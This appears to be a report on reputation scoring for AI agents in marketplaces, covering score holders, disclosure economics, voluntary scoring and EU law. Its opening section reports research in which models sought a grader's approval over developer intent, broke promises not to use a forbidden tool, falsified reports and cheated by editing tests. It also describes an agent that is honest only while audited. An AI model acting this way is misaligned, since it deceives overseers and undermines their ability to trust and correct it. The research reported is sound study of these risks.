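*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this danger in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and the model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' intent behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two models apart, the researchers created conflicts between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend.

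Researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents might say that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, while another copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the model's style matched the grader's preference in both cases, it was following the grader over the leadership.

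Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more on average. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, so they had not simply become more responsive to everything they learned from the documents.

The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

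| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty therefore made it far more honest, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A similar test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, also showed a much larger gap late in training.

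In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied models that another group had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, this training raised one model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points, but another's only from 2 to 15.

If a developer trained a model on marketplace scores, the raters would take the grader's place. The late version's 9 percent suggests that rewarding honesty in the score could produce a great deal of it. But the honesty might depend on what the model believes affects its score. An invoice agent trained this way might check every delivery note while the score included audits, and stop once it learned that the audits had ended. The developer could not tell from better ratings after training whether the agent would stay honest when it believed honesty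 no longer affected its score.

The results don't show that reputation scores have this effect. Graders in reinforcement learning score vast numbers of answers immediately, while clients' ratings are sparse, late and often wrong. A bad rating also doesn't change a deployed model's weights unless a developer trains on it. The evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The models also had no safety training, which might have changed the outcome.

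The experiment complicates Hu and colleagues' claim that agents are insensitive to sanctions, because a model can become very sensitive to what it predicts a grader will reward. But this sensitivity comes from training and every copy of the model shares it, so it is not a result of what happened to B in the invoice market.

### Who or what should hold the score?

Hu and colleagues take their title from dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which one person has two or more distinct personalities. Courts have never settled whether to hold the separate personalities or the whole person responsible. A marketplace faces a similar choice when it decides whether a score belongs to an agent's parts or to the whole agent.

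| Holder | What a good score tells a client | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Agents built on this model tend to do well | Ignores instructions, tools and the operator's care |
| Configuration | This exact setup has done well | Every update may start a new record |
| Operator | This company tends to run good agents | Hides differences between its agents |
| Legal entity | Somebody with assets answers for the work | The assets may be too small |

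A score for the model builds up quickly because it pools evidence from many agents. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A and B may therefore share a model, in which case its score would not show which of them reads the delivery notes. The same model name can also cover different products. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of providers that offered the same model at different numerical precision, and could often distinguish them by their answers alone.

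A score for an agent's configuration best matches what clients want to predict, but few systems record the information it needs. Entries on the reputation cards in *AgentReputation*, for example, list the agent, the task, the kind of check and the outcome, but not the model or instructions the agent was using.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests a prototype that compares an agent's setup with an approved version before each action. It checks the model, the code of one tool and a hash of the instructions, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The prototype stopped every attempt to swap the model when the check was on, and none when it was off. The check also stopped every attempt to replace the instructions, compared with 27 percent when the only defence was the model's refusal to obey the new instructions. Clients' ratings are still needed to find out whether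 the approved setup is any good, because the check only establishes that the agent is using it.

An operator may not want to reveal its instructions to competitors. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove it is running the registered code for its registered user without disclosing the details. Hu and colleagues consider the paper the most serious effort so far.

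It is harder to decide which changes should reset the score. If every edit resets it, an operator loses its record by fixing a spelling mistake and has a reason to delay security fixes. If memory counts as part of the configuration, an agent that takes notes is treated as a new agent after every job. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem and do not resolve it.

A marketplace could reduce the weight of the old record instead of deleting it. In the earlier example, B has succeeded on 950 of 1,000 batches when its operator changes the model. The table shows how B's score under the beta rule depends on the weight given to the old results and how well the new model does.

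| Weight of old results | Just after the change | After 100 batches at 95% | After 100 batches at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| One tenth | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Keeping a tenth of the weight spares a good agent from starting again and still exposes a bad replacement fairly quickly. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* also uses a beta rule in which old ratings fade, though fading with time alone would miss a sudden change. The discount could depend on the kind of change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that an audit could detect a different base model but barely reacted to a change in temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. An agent could therefore lose most of its record when its base model changes, but very little when its temperature changes.

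A reset also helps operators with bad records. If an agent scores 0.40, its operator could raise the score to 0.50 by making a trivial change to the agent's configuration, whitewashing its record without changing its name. The marketplace should therefore never let a configuration change raise a score.

Attaching the score to the operator closes that loophole and helps new agents, because a client can judge them by the operator's other agents. It requires a reliable record of who runs each agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company, from certification. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that nothing currently records the person behind an agent, and that agents can create other agents without registering them.

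A bad score also doesn't compensate a client who has already lost money. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that compensation requires a reliable way to trace the agent's action to somebody a court can hold responsible, and that reputation can't provide one.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company for this purpose, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Identifiable humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. An AI manager would hold a cryptographic key and give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. The law would treat every action under those permissions as the A-corp's own, whichever model or copy carried it out.

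Some researchers argue that holding human owners responsible is not enough, because owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. They think sanctions must also reach the AI whose goals led to the harm. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. Likewise, a bad score for one copy of an agent won't deter another copy with different goals.

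The A-corp is supposed to solve this without anyone having to identify which copies share a goal. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp owns both. If it pays damages, the AIs managing it have fewer resources, which gives them a reason to behave even if they feel no fear and don't care about the law. They also have a reason to share control only with AIs that want the same things. An A-corp that shares control too freely will waste its money and go out of business. The surviving A-corps would be stable enough to hold a reputation.

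This argument depends on AI managers protecting resources for later use, and the models in the market experiments did not seem to weigh future business very carefully. Competition would still remove badly run A-corps, but only after some had harmed their clients. Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, so an A-corp with $1,000 in assets could lose $10,000 of a client's money and be unable to repay most of it. They note that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and they would accept wider liability if it proved necessary.

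An A-corp could also change its model as easily as any other operator could, so its name would not solve the prediction problem. A marketplace would do better to keep two records. A record of accuracy and speed would be attached to the configuration and count for less when the setup changes. A record of thefts, unpaid claims and undisclosed replacements would be attached to the operator or legal entity and keep its weight after such a change. If B's operator installed a new model, clients would treat B's accuracy as uncertain again, but a theft the year before would still count against the operator and every other agent it runs.

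## Is taking part voluntary?

A record of an operator's thefts protects clients only if the operator cannot leave it behind. But most reputation mechanisms are voluntary. Operators can choose whether to have their agents scored, raters can choose whether to report, and consumers can choose whether to follow the scores. Agents may also make their own choices if their operators let them.

| Choice | Free on paper | Forced in practice if |
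|---|---|---|
| Operator has its agent scored | Registration is optional | Clients avoid or refuse unscored agents |
| Rater reports on a job | Nobody has to leave a rating | The marketplace blocks the next job until the client rates the last one |
| Consumer follows the score | Anyone can hire a low scorer | Software assigns jobs by score, or an insurer covers only high scorers |
| Agent uses the mechanism | The agent can decline | The operator's instructions require it |

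Opting out does not always stop the scoring. Under ERC-8004, an operator can list an agent so that clients can find it, without offering it for trust ratings. But according to Xiong and colleagues, the operator states this choice only in a file outside the blockchain, so strangers can still rate the agent.

### How silence becomes bad news

Even a truly optional score can be hard to refuse, because clients may suspect an unscored agent is hiding something. Economists call the resulting disclosure unravelling. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces it to Grossman and Milgrom, who showed in separate 1981 papers that sellers who can prove any true claim end up revealing everything.

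Suppose ten agents have qualities of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and clients pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. Each operator knows its agent's quality and can prove it for free. If all ten stay silent, clients pay the average, $55, so the agents at 60 and above do better by disclosing. The remaining five average 30, so the agents at 40 and 50 disclose. The last three average 20, so the agent at 30 discloses, and then the agent at 20 does too. Only the agent at 10 has nothing to gain, because clients can already work out its quality.

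Now suppose disclosure costs $15, perhaps for an audit. In one stable outcome, the agents at 10, 20 and 30 stay silent and clients pay $20 for each. The agent at 30 stays silent because it would keep only $15 if it disclosed, while the agent at 40 discloses because it would keep $25.

If nobody could disclose, all ten agents would earn $55. With paid disclosure, the agents at 40, 50 and 60 keep $25, $35 and $45. They pay for scores that leave them worse off than if scores did not exist, and each does so by choice because silence would pay even less. Only the agents at 80, 90 and 100 gain. (The example leaves out the benefits of a score to clients, who can match agents to jobs, and any improvement in the agents.)

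### When agents can stay silent

The cost of disclosure is one reason unravelling stops, but it does not always stop it. In the model in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), a firm discloses if its value minus the cost of disclosure is at least what buyers would pay if it stayed silent. The paper shows that every firm may still disclose if the worst cases are bad enough. Suppose the agent at 10 is replaced by a thief that costs its client $200. If the agent at 20 also stayed silent, hiring a silent agent would lose a client $90 on average, so nobody would hire one. The agent at 20 would therefore pay $15 to prove its value.

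Unravelling can also fail because an agent cannot prove that it has no record. Suppose ten newcomers with the same range of qualities join the market, disclosure is again free, and clients cannot tell a newcomer from an agent whose operator is hiding its record. The established agents worth $10, $20, $30 and $40 stay silent, and clients pay about $46 for any agent without a visible record. Clients would pay $55, the newcomers' average worth, if they could identify them, so each newcomer loses about $9 a job. A marketplace could prevent much of this loss by verifying when each operator first registered.

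A pass mark gives agents another way to hide their exact quality. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies buyers who choose among only a few actions, such as hiring or not hiring. Suppose a client hires any agent with an expected quality of at least 70. The seven agents with qualities from 40 to 100 average 70, so if they all prove only that they are "at least 40", the client hires them all. The best agents gain nothing by proving more, and three agents below the client's standard are hired too. The client can prevent this by insisting on the exact score.

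Clients also have to draw the right conclusion when an agent shows no score, and people often fail to. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A marketplace could help by showing how agents without scores have performed on average.

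A company may also stay silent because disclosure is costly. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to earnings forecasts that managers chose to publish. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which managers would have withheld if they all faced the same known cost. The estimates suggest that the cost is high on average and varies widely. An operator that refuses an audit may likewise be protecting its instructions from competitors. Clients cannot tell its reason, so they are as suspicious of it as of an operator with something to hide.

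### From optional score to condition of entry

Cristianini and Scantamburlo use the term "gravitational pull" for systems that become harder to refuse as they grow. Suppose C's operator earns $10,000 a month, and having C scored would cost $2,000 a month in audits and paperwork. If clients who bring in 10 percent of its income set a minimum score, refusing costs the operator $1,000 a month, which is less than the cost of joining. Once the share passes 20 percent, joining is cheaper. Each operator that joins gives clients more scored agents to choose from, which makes it easier for them to insist on a score. When the share reaches 90 percent, refusing costs $9,000 a month, although nobody has made scoring compulsory.

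Optional warrants could become compulsory in the same way if buyers refused goods without them.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo give the example of ORCID, a number that distinguishes researchers who share a name. Many journals now require one, and it can link a researcher to citation indices. They think this could lead to a score that every researcher would have to accept, though they find nothing sinister in it. Agent registries could develop similarly, since it is convenient to attach a score to an identity number that clients require for security.

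A score can also spread beyond its original purpose. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite an account of SCHUFA, the German credit score, which covers three quarters of Germans. People in Germany have to show their rating to rent a home as well as to borrow money.

A gate also changes the balance of power between the people it affects. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite reporting that, on some of its services, Uber may deactivate drivers whose ratings fall below 4.6 stars, and that some drivers put up with bad behaviour from passengers rather than risk a poor review. Similarly, an operator whose agent scores just above a gate's threshold, where losing a point matters most, might let the agent approve a doubtful invoice because the client insists.

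Consumers can feel the pressure too. A manager whose agent fails can blame the score if the agent met the usual minimum, but will otherwise have to explain the failure. Managers may therefore follow the score even if they doubt that it measures much.

Staying out can harm even people who don't want to sell anything. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses auctions in which personal agents bid for shared resources, such as computing power, with an equal budget for each user. It acknowledges that people who have no agent, or don't want theirs to take part, would need another way to have their preferences counted.

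### What agents do when they can decline

In Ng and Shen's simulated marketplace, agents decided when to use the available protections. The mediator was free, and agents sent 57.8 percent of their trades through it. Contracts were less popular, and of the 4,817 proposed, agents rejected 723 and let another 725 expire. According to Ng and Shen, agents saw the penalty for breaking a contract as a risk and could trade directly instead.

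Agents rarely used the complaints system. They lost 1 point for filing a complaint, received 3 in compensation if it succeeded, and were fined 2 if it was false or invalid. The judge checked complaints against a public ledger, so a genuine victim should have gained about 2 points overall. Ng and Shen think the fee and the threat of a fine deterred agents. If so, even a small filing fee can discourage truthful reports, though this was a single run with one model.

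These agents could decline only because the researchers had programmed the option. In a real market, an operator could remove it with one line of instructions. In practice, then, the operator decides whether an agent consents to scoring, so a marketplace that wants meaningful consent has to ask the operator.

### Who chooses to rate

Voluntary ratings give a biased record if satisfied and dissatisfied clients are not equally likely to report. About 70 percent of eBay buyers left ratings in the data that Bolton and colleagues studied, and they cite an analysis in which the average trader's feedback was 99.3 percent positive. If both figures described the same sales, the share of satisfied buyers could be anywhere from 69.5 to 99.5 percent, depending on how many of the buyers who left no rating were satisfied.

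The next table shows how two agents would look under different patterns of reporting.

| Who reports | Agent with 95% good jobs | Agent with 80% good jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 95% positive | 80% positive |
| 80% of satisfied clients, 30% of dissatisfied | 98% positive | 91% positive |
| 20% of satisfied clients, 80% of dissatisfied | 83% positive | 50% positive |

The better agent stays ahead as long as both agents' clients report in the same way. But if the worse agent's operator reminds only clients who seem pleased, that agent's clients may follow the second pattern. If the better agent's clients follow the third, the worse agent leads by 91 to 83, even though every client rates honestly.

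Dividing positive ratings by all jobs, instead of by all ratings, can help. In the second pattern, this gives the better agent 76 percent and the worse one 64, which restores most of the true gap. But it would greatly lower the better agent's score if few of its satisfied clients left ratings. At the least, a marketplace should publish the number of jobs beside the number of ratings, and send its own reminders to all clients so that operators cannot choose who gets them.

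Making every client rate every job would prevent missing ratings but might not add much information, since a client in a hurry can just click five stars. It would be better to collect facts automatically, such as how long a job took or whether the client reversed a payment, and leave opinions optional. The marketplace could also pay a random sample of clients to review their jobs carefully, then compare their reviews with the voluntary ratings to estimate any bias and correct for it.

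### Ways to leave without losing everything

Competition between scorers lets an operator switch if one of them treats its agent unfairly. It also lets operators shop for a flattering score. Suppose three scorers each make random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. An agent that deserves an 80 would get about 84 on average from the most generous of them. A marketplace can prevent this by requiring operators to publish every score they obtain. Cristianini and Scantamburlo also think several separate scores might be safer and more stable than one combined score, because linking everything together creates interactions that nobody has studied.

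An agent loses less by leaving a marketplace if its record is portable. Under the beta rule, an agent with a thousand good jobs starts again at 0.50 if it moves to a marketplace without access to its history. ERC-8004 prevents this because any marketplace can read the same public ratings. However, errors in a portable record also follow the agent. For example, a marketplace whose software ignores withdrawals will still count a false rating after the rater has withdrawn it.

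Appeals therefore need to be portable too. If a reviewer finds that a rating was false, the marketplace should attach the decision to the agent's record, and other marketplaces should agree to respect it. The operator also needs to know which jobs lowered its agent's score in order to challenge it.

None of this helps an operator that objects to scoring altogether. The marketplace could offer such operators unscored work with other safeguards. For example, an unscored agent could prepare payments for a person to approve, or approve small payments itself against a full deposit. The alternative has to pay reasonably well to be a real choice. C's operator, which would keep $8,000 a month after paying for a score, has little reason to accept unscored work worth $1,000.

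### The case for compulsory scoring

If bad agents can leave a voluntary system, the system may record mainly the agents that clients had the least reason to fear. Leaving is easy for software, and Gatta and colleagues point out that operators can automate creating and coordinating new identities.

Unravelling partly answers this argument, since cautious clients can avoid unscored agents. But it doesn't protect people who never chose the agent. A client might hire a cheap unscored agent that leaks suppliers' bank details, because the suppliers bear most of the loss. The case for making participation compulsory is therefore much stronger for preventing harm to outsiders than for preventing slow or mediocre work, which clients can judge for themselves. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that markets may need strict rules on credentials, registration and monitoring when agents deal with others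 outside their local market.

If taking part is compulsory, operators and clients also can't avoid a scorer's errors. For instance, a requirement to use a plain average of the ERC-8004 ratings would force them to depend on numbers that anyone can change for less than a cent on some blockchains. This would hurt small operators most, because they have less money for audits and appeals.

A reasonable compromise would be to require any agent that can move money to carry its operator's record of thefts and unpaid claims, while leaving ratings of quality optional. Operators could choose among approved record keepers that share their findings, so there would be no need for a single scorer. Many countries treat car insurance similarly, requiring drivers to buy it but letting them choose the insurer.

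### What EU law restricts

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, but the ban protects people, so scoring an AI agent does not in itself break it. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the enforcement provisions since 2 August 2025. No authority had announced any action under the ban when the privacy organisation FPF published its analysis, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

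The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* in principle exclude scores given to companies from the ban on social scoring. They also exclude ordinary user ratings of a service, such as a driver's stars, unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate people. However, they count reliability and performance at work among the personal characteristics that a banned score might use.

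The ban could therefore sometimes cover an operator who is one person. Suppose a developer runs C alone, under their own name. If a low score keeps C out of the invoice market, the ban probably doesn't apply, because the score comes from invoice work and affects only invoice work. But if a bank's AI system used C's record to judge the developer's reliability and refused them a mortgage, the ban could apply, because the score would be about a person and would harm them in an unrelated context.

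Setting up a company would weaken the developer's protection but might not end it. Under the guidelines, the ban may cover a company's score if the score combines evaluations of individuals and directly affects them, as it might with a firm's employees. The guidelines do not discuss companies with one owner. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding.

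Data protection law gives individuals further rights. FPF describes a ruling on SCHUFA in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A scorer therefore can't always avoid responsibility by arguing that the bank was free to ignore the score. In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand meaningful information about how an automated decision was made. The developer behind C might be able to use these rights, but the company behind B could not.

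The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 has given businesses some protection. It requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their rankings, give reasons for suspending a seller, and usually give 30 days' notice before removing one. All but small platforms must also have a system for handling complaints. But the regulation covers only platforms where businesses sell to consumers, so it would protect operators in a shop for household agents but not in the invoice market, where the clients are businesses.

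The EU may soon repeal the P2B Regulation. The Council of the EU's compromise text of 17 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still includes the repeal. According to Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, one obstacle is that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, relies on some of the regulation's definitions. The repeal was only a proposal in June, so the regulation still appears to be in force in December 2026.

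If the repeal goes ahead, sellers will lose the notice period. They could still complain under the Digital Services Act, but only about decisions based on illegal content or an alleged breach of the platform's terms. An operator whose agent had only dropped in the rankings would probably have no grounds for a complaint.
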